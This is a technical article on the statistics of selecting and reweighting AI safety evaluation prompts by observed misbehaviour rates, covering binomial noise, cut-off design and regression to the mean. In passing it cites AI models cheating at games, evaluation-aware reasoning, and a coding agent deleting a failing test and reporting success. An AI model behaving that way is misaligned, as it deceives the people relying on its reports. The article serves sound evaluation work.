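# Filtering and Rebalancing Evaluation Prompts by Observed Misbehaviour Rate

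## What it means to select prompts by how often the model misbehaves

To test a language model for misbehaviour, evaluators give it a set of prompts and grade what it does. It might misbehave by giving a recipe for a poison or, as a coding agent, by deleting a failing test and reporting success. The grader is a person, a program or another language model. Many evaluators now run the model ten or thirty times on each prompt instead of once, and use the results to decide which prompts stay in the evaluation and how much each one counts. They might drop every prompt on which the model never misbehaved, since running those again costs money and seldom reveals any misbehaviour.

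Selecting prompts by how often the model misbehaves can make an evaluation more sensitive and reduce the resources it needs. It also changes the set of prompts over which the final percentage is calculated, and if the evaluator is careless, it makes that percentage wrong.

### Why a single prompt has a rate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. An early pick can change everything that follows, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time.

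Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small open models, at a range of temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict across five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips and to a grader that is not perfectly consistent.

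So it makes more sense to ask how often a prompt makes the model misbehave than whether it does. A rollout is one complete run of the model on a prompt, graded as misbehaviour or not. It may be a single reply from a chatbot or several hundred actions by an agent. The prompt's true rate, p, is the probability that a rollout on it counts as misbehaviour. Evaluators can't see p directly. They see the observed rate, k/n, where k is the number of rollouts graded as misbehaviour out of n.

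Other papers use different names for the true rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) studies right and wrong answers instead of misbehaviour, and its "P(correct)" is the same idea applied to the probability of a right answer.

A prompt's true rate, p, also depends on the model, the temperature and the grader's instructions. Larsen's copyright request has an observed rate of 35% if only full answers count as misbehaviour, and 90% if partial answers also count. The prompt's wording matters just as much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short script containing a function for random numbers, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the researchers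 renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

### How far ten rollouts can stray from the truth

If the rollouts on a prompt are independent and p stays the same throughout, the number of bad ones follows a binomial distribution, written k ~ Bin(n, p). It is the distribution of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The chance of exactly k bad rollouts is

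P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts are the bad ones.

If a prompt has a true rate of 10% and is run ten times, the formula gives a 35% chance of no bad rollouts, a 39% chance of one, a 19% chance of two and a 7% chance of three or more. The observed rate can therefore easily be 0%, and occasionally it will be 30% or more. It typically differs from the true rate by about the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 9.5 percentage points here and would be 3 points with 100 rollouts.

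The coin model assumes that runs are independent and share the same probability p of misbehaviour. Larsen's 20 runs per request cover four temperatures, so they don't share a single p, and the binomial formula applies only within one temperature. Rollouts that share something, such as a cached web page that an agent reads every time, are not independent. The coin model still describes repeated sampling at fixed settings well, and Zhang and colleagues base their whole analysis on it.

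An observed rate of zero is weak evidence for a true rate of zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single reply per request, always taking the most likely token, it answered harmfully on 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who sampled only ten replies per request would have seen no harmful answers to many of those requests and classified them as safe.

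### Filtering and rebalancing

Evaluators use observed misbehaviour rates to change a prompt set in two ways. Both start with a pool, which is the full set of candidate prompts before any are removed or reweighted, and a batch of selection rollouts, which evaluators use to decide whether to remove or reweight each prompt.

Filtering keeps only the prompts whose observed misbehaviour rate falls between two cut-offs. Suppose five prompts get ten rollouts each and produce 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10 bad rollouts. With cut-offs at 20% and 80%, the evaluator keeps only the prompts with 4 and 7. The model's behaviour seems to vary on these prompts, so a small change in it can show up as either a higher or a lower rate.

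Rebalancing instead sets the share of the evaluation that each range of misbehaviour rates gets. The evaluator groups the prompts by observed rate, chooses a share for each group (the difficulty mix), and then weights or resamples the prompts to match. Suppose that in a set of 100 prompts, 70 have low rates averaging 2%, 20 have middling rates averaging 30%, and 10 have high rates averaging 80%. The plain average is 15.4%. If the evaluator wants each group to count for a third, each low-rate prompt gets a weight of about 0.48, each middling one 1.67 and each high-rate one 3.33, and the average becomes 37.3%. Drawing ten prompts at random from each group would give the same average in expectation, but with more noise. The increase comes entirely from the change in mix, because the model's behaviour on each prompt is the same.

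Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use such a filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which tests whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can tell when something added to the prompt has changed the model's behaviour. They run each problem 30 times with the addition and 30 times without it. Their original rule kept a problem only if the behaviour was more frequent with the addition. They have since replaced that rule because many problems passed it by chance, and using the same rollouts to measure the effect on those problems would exaggerate it.

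Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, uses a similar rule. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples 16 answers to each maths problem and discards the problem if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, because it learns from the contrast between answers to the same problem. Later methods favour problems that the model solves about half the time, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Trainers don't need to publish the success rate on the remaining problems, but evaluators usually do want to publish a rate, and selecting prompts this way can distort it.

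### A pool of 1,000 prompts

The worked examples from here on use an invented pool of prompts. We know the distribution of its true misbehaviour rates, which evaluators of a real model never do, so we can check each method against the right answer.

The pool has 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator runs the model ten times on each. The prompts' true misbehaviour rates follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution. A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its two numbers set its shape. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, here 0.5/5, or 10%. About 230 of the prompts have a true rate below 1%, though none has a rate of exactly zero. Half are below roughly 5%, and only about 15 are above 50%.

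That shape fits a reasonably well-behaved model, and Jones and colleagues also found many prompts with small but non-zero rates. The distribution differs in other prompt pools. Zhang and colleagues ran four models 50 times per question on four benchmarks. Success rates clustered near the two extremes on grade-school maths but spread across the whole range on harder reasoning questions.

The table gives the expected number of prompts at each possible score. For comparison, the last column describes a different pool, in which every prompt has a true rate of 10%.

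| Bad rollouts out of 10 | Observed rate | Expected prompts in the invented pool | Expected prompts if every true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 547 | 349 |
| 1 | 10% | 202 | 387 |
| 2 | 20% | 109 | 194 |
| 3 | 30% | 63 | 57 |
| 4 | 40% | 37 | 11 |
| 5 | 50% | 21 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 11 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of counts add up to 999 because of rounding, and a real run would scatter around these expected values.

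The last column shows the comparison pool, where all prompts are equally risky. Their observed rates still run from 0% to 50%, so an evaluator who sorted them into "safe" and "dangerous" would be sorting them by chance. In the invented pool, some of the spread reflects real differences in risk. About 41 prompts there show five or more bad rollouts, compared with one or two prompts in the comparison pool.

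A formula from Zhang and colleagues shows how much of the spread is real. They split the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from random sampling within each prompt. Applied to the observed rate of one prompt drawn from the pool, the split is

variance of k/n = σ² + (μ − μ² − σ²)/n,

where μ is the mean of the true rates and σ² is their variance. In the invented pool μ is 0.10 and σ² is 0.015. With ten rollouts the second term is 0.0075, so the total is 0.0225, and a third of the variation between observed rates is pure luck. With 100 rollouts per prompt, luck would account for about a twentieth.

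### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Once an evaluator has filtered a pool, the phrase "the misbehaviour rate" can refer to at least four different numbers.

Ten rollouts are too few to pin down a single prompt's true misbehaviour rate. Suppose the model misbehaves in three of ten rollouts on a prompt. The observed rate is 30%, but a true rate of 15% would produce exactly three bad rollouts 13% of the time, and a true rate of 45% would do so 17% of the time.

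Another is the mean true rate of the whole pool, which is 10% in the invented example. This is much easier to estimate. Some prompts' observed rates are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel and the plain average over all 10,000 rollouts is a good estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average is unbiased.

The prompts that survive the filter have a higher mean true rate than the pool. If the evaluator keeps every prompt with between one and nine bad rollouts, about 453 of the 1,000 survive, and their true rates average 18%. That is nearly double the pool's average, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Estimating the rate from the selection rollouts would give a still higher figure, because some of those prompts passed the cut-off by chance. The 18% figure is correct for the 453 prompts but not for the whole pool.

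The last rate is how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, across all its real conversations. We can't calculate this rate from the pool alone, because people wrote or collected those prompts to provoke misbehaviour. Suppose that 1 in 500 real conversations resembles the prompts in the pool and that the model never misbehaves in the rest. The rate in ordinary use is then 10% divided by 500, or 1 in 5,000 conversations. Jones and colleagues define one distribution of queries for evaluation and another for deployment, and they note that failures may be more likely in deployment.

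The gap can be very large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harassment score of 0.822 on a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, so about 18% of the outputs broke the company's policy. On a sample meant to resemble normal traffic, the estimated rate was about 0.056% of conversation turns, some 300 times lower. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and repeats this for a newer model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

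To estimate how often a new model misbehaves in ordinary use, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the older model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and grades it. The company can repeat the measurement on live traffic after release, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the forecasts with the rates later observed in production, counted per 100,000 turns. The GPT-5.5 card describes the method as experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. But the method samples from the conversations whose misbehaviour rate it is meant to estimate. A pool of prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour can be reweighted to match ordinary use only if the evaluator knows how common each kind of prompt is there.

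## Deciding whether to filter, and where to set the cut-offs

Filtering helps an evaluator test whether a change, such as a new safety instruction or another round of training, affects the model's behaviour, but it gives a misleading estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

### Why middling prompts show a change more clearly

Suppose that adding a warning to the model's instructions makes misbehaviour a little less likely on every prompt. Statisticians usually describe such a change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a shift in log-odds cannot push a rate below 0% or above 100%. If the warning lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a true rate of 50% falls to 37.8%, but a true rate of 2% falls only to 1.2%.

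The evaluator needs fewer rollouts to detect the warning's effect on the 50% prompt than on the 2% prompt, even though rollouts on the 50% prompt are noisier. The variance of a single graded rollout is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is only about 0.02 when p is 2%. But a small shift in log-odds moves the rate by p(1 − p) times the shift, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with the square root of p(1 − p). The effect is therefore largest relative to the noise when p is near 50%. For the warning's effect to be twice its standard error, the evaluator needs about 130 rollouts with the warning and 130 without on the 50% prompt, and about 2,100 of each on the 2% prompt.

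The same quantity appears in item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, where p(1 − p) measures how much one answer reveals about a candidate's ability. It falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses this to justify keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. But those pass rates are averages over many agents, so a task at 50% could be one that half the agents always solve and the other half never solve. Such a task has no variance for any single agent.

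The case for prompts with middling rates also assumes that the change being measured shifts the log-odds of misbehaviour by the same amount on every prompt. If a change halves the rate on every prompt, it is easiest to detect on high-rate prompts, since a fall from 90% to 45% is easier to see than one from 50% to 25%. Training that teaches a model to refuse one category of request will affect that category, whatever its rates were. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect should set wide cut-offs.

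When the misbehaviour rate is at an extreme, there may be nothing to measure. *PRISM* (2026) describes attempts to reduce unsafe tool calls by adjusting a model's internal activations. On one validation set, two Qwen models made none of these calls in 340 unadjusted responses. Because there were no calls to reduce, the rule for setting the strength of the adjustment set it to zero. On other prompts, the same models took unsafe actions at rates of 2.4% and 1.0%.

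The opposite problem arose in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents doing company work. The models originally chosen scored near the maximum, so the researchers dropped GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 6 Astra and added two Seed models. Scores in the pilot also varied so little that the researchers ran two rounds instead of the one their planned rule called for. Swapping models restores some room for scores to vary, but the results then apply to the weaker models.

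### Experiments that need both outcomes on one prompt

Some experiments can only use prompts on which the model's behaviour varies from one run to the next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) investigated which sentences in a model's written reasoning determine its final answer. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the answers with those it gave when the sentence stayed in. This comparison can't detect a sentence's effect if the model always reaches the same answer.

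They ran a DeepSeek model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, meaning three to seven correct answers in ten runs. They then took one correct and one incorrect solution from each problem, which gave them 20 pieces of reasoning to analyse.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Thought Branches* when they studied what influences a model that screens job applicants, a question closer to safety. They write that their method "hinges on variability", and they chose Qwen3-8B partly because its answers varied. They ran it 100 times on each prompt in an existing set and kept eight prompts, on which it recommended an interview 46.3% of the time on average. The filter does little harm in either study, because neither reports the success rate or the interview rate as a finding. But it limits the findings to close decisions.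 A sentence that changes the model's answer when it is evenly split may have no effect on a prompt where the model answers the same way 99 times in 100.

A minimum count can replace a minimum rate. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared two kinds of remark that a model makes in its reasoning when it recognises a test: that the user is testing what it can do, or that the user is testing what it will refuse. One of their experiments needed several examples of each kind from the same prompt. They had 500 rollouts per prompt and kept the 44 of 52 prompts that had at least five examples of each kind. Five in 500 is 1%, far below any cut-off mentioned so far. A count suits an experiment that needs a set number of examples, because extra rollouts can supply them even when the behaviour is rare.

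Another way to get both outcomes is to adjust the task. In a 2026 report on cheating at games, Gerson and Aditya had models play noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a strong program. A model could cheat, or it could give up points for hints. As the researchers required more points per hint, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro used fewer hints and cheated more. The researchers ran 20 rollouts at each setting, which showed how behaviour changed across settings and gave them examples of o3 doing both at the same setting. They then reran o3 from successive stages of four of those games to see which actions made cheating more likely. Adjusting the task avoids discarding prompts, but each setting is a new prompt with its own true rate.

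### What a filter throws away

In the running pool, about 547 of the 1,000 prompts produce no bad rollouts in ten. Their mean true rate is only 3.3%, but there are so many of them that they account for about 18% of the pool's misbehaviour. If the evaluator ran each of them ten more times, about 128 would produce at least one bad rollout.

The next table shows how the pool changes as the cut-offs tighten. The last column gives the average of p(1 − p) over the kept prompts, divided by its average over the whole pool. This ratio measures how much information a new rollout on the kept prompts provides, relative to one on the whole pool, about a change that shifts every prompt's log-odds by the same amount.

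| Bad rollouts out of 10 on kept prompts | Prompts kept | Mean true rate | Share of the pool's misbehaviour | Information per new rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 (no filter) | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 to 9 | 453 | 18% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 2 to 8 | 250 | 24% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 3 to 7 | 138 | 30% | 41% | 2.5 |

Most of the gain comes from dropping the prompts with no bad rollouts. Narrowing the cut-offs from "2 to 8" to "3 to 7" removes another 112 prompts and makes each rollout only about 16% more informative. The conclusions then rest on fewer kinds of situation.

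Selecting the prompts also takes rollouts. Suppose the evaluator would otherwise run 10,000 rollouts on the whole pool every time the model changes. With the "2 to 8" prompts, about 4,600 would give the same precision, which is 5,400 fewer per test. Selection took 10,000 rollouts, so filtering reduces the total only from the second test onward.

Filtering doesn't help estimate how often the model misbehaves overall, because more data on the "2 to 8" prompts only makes the estimate of their own 24% rate more precise. Ndzomga found a similar difference between ranking agents and predicting their scores. Across eight benchmarks, the best small subsets of tasks put agents in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. But the share of the variation in scores that the subsets could predict fell from 90% in the easiest test to 54% in the hardest.

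An evaluator who can't afford to run the whole pool has better ways to shrink it than filtering by misbehaviour rate. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating More with Less* that a random sample of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's rate. They compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks for AI agents, none of which required running the agent under test. Spreading the sample over different types of task often gave the best estimate of the overall success rate. When they chose 100 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way, the estimate for GPT-5.2 Codex was off by 0.8 percentage points, and the cost fell from $225 to $47.

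Having another language model judge which tasks looked hard worked better for finding failures. On the same benchmark, 53.0% of the tasks chosen that way exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. A sample chosen to find failures can therefore give a poor estimate of how often they occur.

Low-rate prompts also help detect an update that goes badly wrong. If an update raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by 3, a prompt with a true rate of 2% jumps to 29%. An evaluator who has deleted all such prompts would miss this increase. It's sensible to keep a random sample of them and run it now and then, even when the main test uses only prompts with mid-range rates.

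Prompts at either extreme may also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues read 18 grade-school maths questions that Llama 70B nearly always got wrong, with much the same answer each time, and found that 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous. A prompt on which the model appears to misbehave ten times out of ten is worth checking in the same way, because the fault may lie in the grader's instructions. A filter that removes the prompt without flagging it would hide evidence of that fault.

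### How well ten rollouts sort the prompts

The chance that a prompt passes a filter is the sum of the binomial probabilities for every number of bad rollouts within the cut-offs. With ten rollouts and cut-offs of 20% and 80%, a prompt passes if it has two to eight bad rollouts. The table gives the chance of passing for several true rates, with ten or more rollouts and the same cut-offs.

| True rate | Kept with 10 rollouts | Kept with 30 | Kept with 100 |
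|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| 30% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 97.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A prompt with a true misbehaviour rate of 50% will almost certainly pass the filter, and one with a rate of 5% will usually fail. But about 832 of the pool's 1,000 prompts have a true rate under 20%, so even a small chance of passing lets many of them through. About 111 of the 250 prompts that pass have a true rate below the 20% cut-off, and the filter rejects about 29 of the 168 prompts that should pass.

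With 100 rollouts per prompt, only about 25 low-rate prompts wrongly pass the filter, and about 15 prompts that should pass are excluded. Prompts exactly on a cut-off pass roughly half the time, however many rollouts the evaluator runs. This matters little, since a prompt with a 19% misbehaviour rate is about as useful as one with a 21% rate.

The extra precision is expensive. With 1,000 prompts, running a hundred rollouts per prompt instead of ten raises the total from 10,000 to 100,000. That may be affordable for short chatbot replies, but for agents, Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 per SWE-bench task. At that price, 10,000 rollouts would cost about $33,000 and 100,000 would cost about $326,000.

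### A fixed minimum effect or a significance test

Some evaluators select prompts by the total effect of a change, which is the rate with the change minus the rate without it. Guan and colleagues originally accepted any prompt with a positive observed effect, but this rule lets through about half of the prompts on which the change does nothing.

One remedy is to require a minimum effect. Macar and colleagues ran a model on each of a set of multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. A question whose hint had no effect could still pass by chance. The probability is highest, at 9%, when the model gives the hinted answer on half its runs without the hint, and falls to about 1% when it gives that answer on only 10% of them.

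Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, chose the minimum effect and the number of rollouts together. They measured how features of a case, such as a patient's sex, change how often a model gives a particular answer. Each comparison has two arms, one with the feature present and one with it absent, and n rollouts in each. If the answer's true rates in the two arms are p₁ and p₀, the standard deviation of the observed effect is

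√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/n].

The standard deviation of the difference between the two measured rates is largest when both true rates are 50%, where it equals 1/√(2n) for n rollouts per arm. That is 7.1 percentage points with 100 rollouts per arm and 2.2 points with 1,000, so a minimum effect of 8 points is just over one standard deviation in the first case and about three and a half in the second. In this worst case, a feature with no effect passes with probability 0.14 at 100 rollouts per arm and 0.00018 at 1,000. Out of 1,000 features with no effect, up to about 140 would pass at 100 rollouts per arm, and probably none at 1,000. The researchers chose 1,000 rollouts and a minimum effect of 8 points.

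A significance test seems the more natural choice. It checks whether the observed effect is too large to be luck, given its standard error. Guan and colleagues now use one such test, the Wald rule. The rise needed to pass depends on the prompt's misbehaviour rate. With 1,000 rollouts per arm, a rise from 2% to 3.2% passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, while near 50% the rise has to reach about 3.7 percentage points.

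Bürger and colleagues rejected such a test because their final score for each case divides by the measured effect, so a slight error in a small effect makes the score very inaccurate. A rise of 1.2 points may be significant, but its standard error is about 0.7 points, more than half the effect. At their minimum of 8 points, the standard error is at most 2.2 points. Even then, the estimated score for a case whose true score is 0.5 has a standard deviation of up to 0.082. With 100 rollouts, that standard deviation would be 0.21, which makes a single case nearly worthless. They also doubt that an effect of one percentage point means the feature was an important factor in the answer.

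Their reasoning is sound for a score that divides by the effect, but it applies less well to rare misbehaviour. A change that makes a coding agent delete files in 5% of rollouts instead of 1% would fail an 8-point minimum, although most people would want to know about it. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the change makes a difference, a significance test is the better filter, with a stricter level when there are many prompts, because at a one-sided level of 2.5%, about 25 of every 1,000 ineffective changes would pass.

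One thousand rollouts per arm is a lot, and Bürger and colleagues drew 2,000 because they used separate rollouts to select cases and to measure them. For one medical dataset, with 500 patients and 23 versions of each patient's file, the full plan came to 23 million rollouts, or roughly 1,000 GPU hours for a fairly small model. To reduce this, they first ran only 200 rollouts with each feature absent, and ran the full number only if the effect looked larger than 3 points. This screening discards at most 9% of the cases whose true effect is exactly 8 points, and fewer than 0.1% of those at 15 points. It usually reduced the computation by a factor of two to five.

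The same method works on the running pool. An evaluator who wants 100 rollouts on each useful prompt can start with ten on every prompt and continue only with the about 453 prompts that have at least one bad rollout and at least one good one. This takes about 51,000 rollouts instead of 100,000, but it drops 11% of the prompts with a true misbehaviour rate of 20% and 3% of those with a rate of 30%.

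### From the question to the cut-offs

An evaluator can reach a decision by working through these steps in order, before looking at any results.

1. Write down the number to be reported. If it is a misbehaviour rate for the pool, don't filter. Spend any spare money on new prompts, because, as the variance formula from Zhang and colleagues shows, extra rollouts can't reduce the part of the error that comes from differences between prompts. Going from 10 to 100 rollouts on each of the 1,000 prompts only cuts the standard error of the average from 0.47 to 0.40 percentage points. Ten rollouts on each of 10,000 similar prompts cost the same and bring it down to 0.15.

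2. If the number is the effect of a change, check whether the whole pool would already show it. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds takes the invented pool's average from 10% to 6.8%. With ten rollouts per prompt before and after, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so nobody needs a filter to see it. Filtering makes sense if the evaluator will repeat the test often enough to recover the cost of selection, or if the expected change is much smaller.

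3. If the experiment needs examples of both outcomes from each prompt, decide how many and use that count as the rule. Add a limit on the rate only if the method needs close decisions, as the studies of individual reasoning sentences do.

4. To set cut-offs on a rate, choose one true rate that the filter should nearly always keep and one that it should nearly always reject, then find the number of rollouts that separates them. Say the evaluator wants to keep at least 90% of prompts at 30% and at most 10% of prompts at 10%, with a lower cut-off of 20%. Ten rollouts fail on both counts, at 85% and 26%. Twenty-five are just enough, at 91% and 9.8%. If that costs too much, use a screening round or accept a less tidy set.

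5. To select on an effect, use a fixed minimum if a later calculation divides by that effect, and a significance test if the only question is whether the change does anything.

6. Decide in advance how many prompts must survive. Ndzomga left one benchmark, SciCode, out of the main results because only four of its 65 tasks fell between 30% and 70%. Guan and colleagues don't report a result when fewer than 10% of the problems pass their filter. If too few survive, loosening the cut-offs until enough prompts pass mostly adds the ones that pass by luck. The better course is to write harder prompts, or to report that the model rarely varies on this pool.

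## Why kept prompts score differently when they are run again

Suppose an evaluator runs each of the pool's 1,000 prompts ten times, keeps the prompts with two to eight bad rollouts, and then runs those prompts ten more times. The model, the temperature and the grader stay the same. The kept prompts have a misbehaviour rate of 31.5% on the first batch and about 24.4% on the second. The first figure was too high because the evaluator used the same rollouts to choose the prompts and to measure them.

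### How a filter selects luck

An observed rate has two parts:

observed rate = true rate + luck.

The misbehaviour rate observed in one batch of rollouts is the prompt's true rate plus luck, which averages zero over many batches. The evaluator sees only the observed rate, so a filter that favours high observed rates keeps prompts with high true rates and also prompts that happened to misbehave more than usual in that batch. When the evaluator runs the kept prompts again, their true rates are the same but the new luck averages zero, so their observed rates fall on average.

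The simplest case is the comparison pool from the first section, where every prompt has a true rate of 10%. Cut-offs of 20% and 80% keep about 264 of its 1,000 prompts. The kept prompts have an average observed rate of 23.2%, but they average 10% on new rollouts, because their first rollouts showed more misbehaviour only by chance.

In the running example, the kept prompts still produce bad rollouts at a higher rate than the discarded ones when both are run again, but the gap is smaller. The 250 kept prompts fall from about 788 bad rollouts in their first 2,500 to about 609 in the next 2,500, while the 750 discarded prompts rise from about 212 in their first 7,500 to about 391 in the next 7,500. The total is about 1,000 both times, so the unweighted average over the whole pool stays accurate.

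The drop from 31.5% to 24.4% is an example of regression to the mean, in which prompts picked for an extreme observed rate tend to score closer to the pool's average when run again. An evaluator who publishes the 31.5% reports an overestimate, known as the winner's curse, because the prompts were selected for their high rates in that same measurement.

### The expected true rate behind each score

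A prompt with five bad rollouts in ten might have a true rate of 50%, or it might have a true rate of 30% and have produced more bad rollouts than expected by chance. Which is more likely depends partly on how many prompts in the pool have each true rate. Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying the share of prompts with each true rate by the probability of the observed count at that rate.

If the true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the density at a true rate p is proportional to

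p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The probability of k bad rollouts out of n is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Multiplying the two gives

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1),

which has the shape of another Beta distribution, with a + k and b + n − k as its two numbers. Taking its mean gives

expected true rate given k = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

The formula in effect adds a + b rollouts to every prompt's record, a of them bad. In the running pool, a is 0.5, b is 4.5 and n is 10, so the formula becomes (0.5 + k)/15.

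| Bad rollouts out of 10 | Observed rate | Expected rate on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 36.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 70.0% |

Every gap from the pool's 10% average shrinks to two thirds of its size. Five bad rollouts are 40 points above the average, and the expected true rate is 26.7 points above it. The same formula, rearranged, shows where the fraction comes from:

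expected true rate = μ + [n/(a + b + n)] × (k/n − μ),

where μ is the pool's average. With ten rollouts the fraction in square brackets is 10/15.

These figures are averages over all the prompts with a given score. The roughly 21 prompts with five bad rollouts have true rates that average 36.7%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. About 18 of them have true rates below 50%, because low-rate prompts are so common in this pool that even the small share that get five bad rollouts by chance outnumber the prompts that really do misbehave half the time.

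The two-thirds figure happens to match the one in the study that gave regression its name. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. On average, the children's heights were two thirds as far from the population average as their parents' heights were. Galton's explanation was that children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose average height is close to the population average.

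But the effect also appears in the earlier measurement when the selection is made on the later one. Galton found that the parents of an unusually tall person were, on average, only a third as far from the mean height as that person was. Likewise, if an evaluator picks the prompts with five bad rollouts in the second batch, their average rate in the first batch is 36.7%. The prompts did not change between the batches. Two measurements that agree only partly will show this pattern whichever one the evaluator selects on.

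### What happens to the average of a filtered set

Because the formula is linear in k, the two-thirds rule also applies to the average of any set of prompts chosen by their counts. The next table gives the results for several filters on the running pool.

| Bad rollouts out of 10 on kept prompts | Prompts kept | Rate on the selection rollouts | Rate on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 547 | 0% | 3.3% |
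| 1 to 9 | 453 | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 to 8 | 250 | 31.5% | 24.4% |
| 3 to 7 | 138 | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| 5 to 10 | 41 | 58.2% | 42.2% |

An evaluator who wants a set of "dangerous" prompts might keep only those with an observed misbehaviour rate of 50% or above. That set's rate falls by 16 points when the prompts are run again, and most of them have true rates below the cut-off. The drop is largest for a single prompt picked as the worst in the pool. That prompt will most often have nine bad rollouts out of ten, but prompts with that score have an average true rate of 63%.

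A larger pool doesn't shrink the gap between the two scores. With 10,000 prompts of the same kind, the "2 to 8" filter would keep about 2,500, which would again average 31.5% on the selection rollouts and 24.4% on new ones. The error bar around 31.5% would be narrower, so the wrong figure would look more trustworthy.

Filtering prompts by the effect of a change has the same problem. Suppose the model misbehaves half the time with or without a hint in the prompt. An evaluator who runs each prompt 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then keeps only the prompts where the rate went up, will see an average rise of about 11 percentage points on them, which will fall to zero on new rollouts.

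Grouping prompts by their first score distorts before-and-after comparisons even if the evaluator keeps every prompt. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before an intervention. Afterwards, the quiet neurons seem more active and the active ones less so, although the population's overall activity hasn't changed. In the running example's pool, a safety warning that has no effect would appear to cut misbehaviour from 58.2% to 42.2% on the worst prompts and raise it from 0% to 3.3% on the best.

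### What sets the direction and the size

For any set of prompts chosen by observed rate, the overstatement is

(1 − r) × (m − μ),

where m is the kept prompts' average on the selection rollouts, μ is the pool's average, and r is the share of the variance between observed rates that comes from real differences between prompts, which is two thirds in the running pool. The "2 to 8" filter gives (1/3) × (31.5% − 10%), or about 7 points.

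Whether the misbehaviour rate rises or falls on a rerun depends on whether the kept prompts started below or above the pool's average. In the running pool, the "2 to 8" set is well above the average, so its rate falls. In a mirror-image pool, where the model misbehaves 90% of the time on average, the same filter would keep prompts with a rate of 68.5% at first and 75.6% when run again. An evaluator who expects reruns always to lower the rate would mistake that rise for a real worsening in the model's behaviour.

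How much the scores change on a rerun depends on the number of rollouts and on how much the prompts' true rates differ. Every pool in the next table has an average true rate of 10%, and the cut-offs are always 20% and 80%.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Rollouts per prompt | Prompts kept | Rate on selection rollouts | Rate on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
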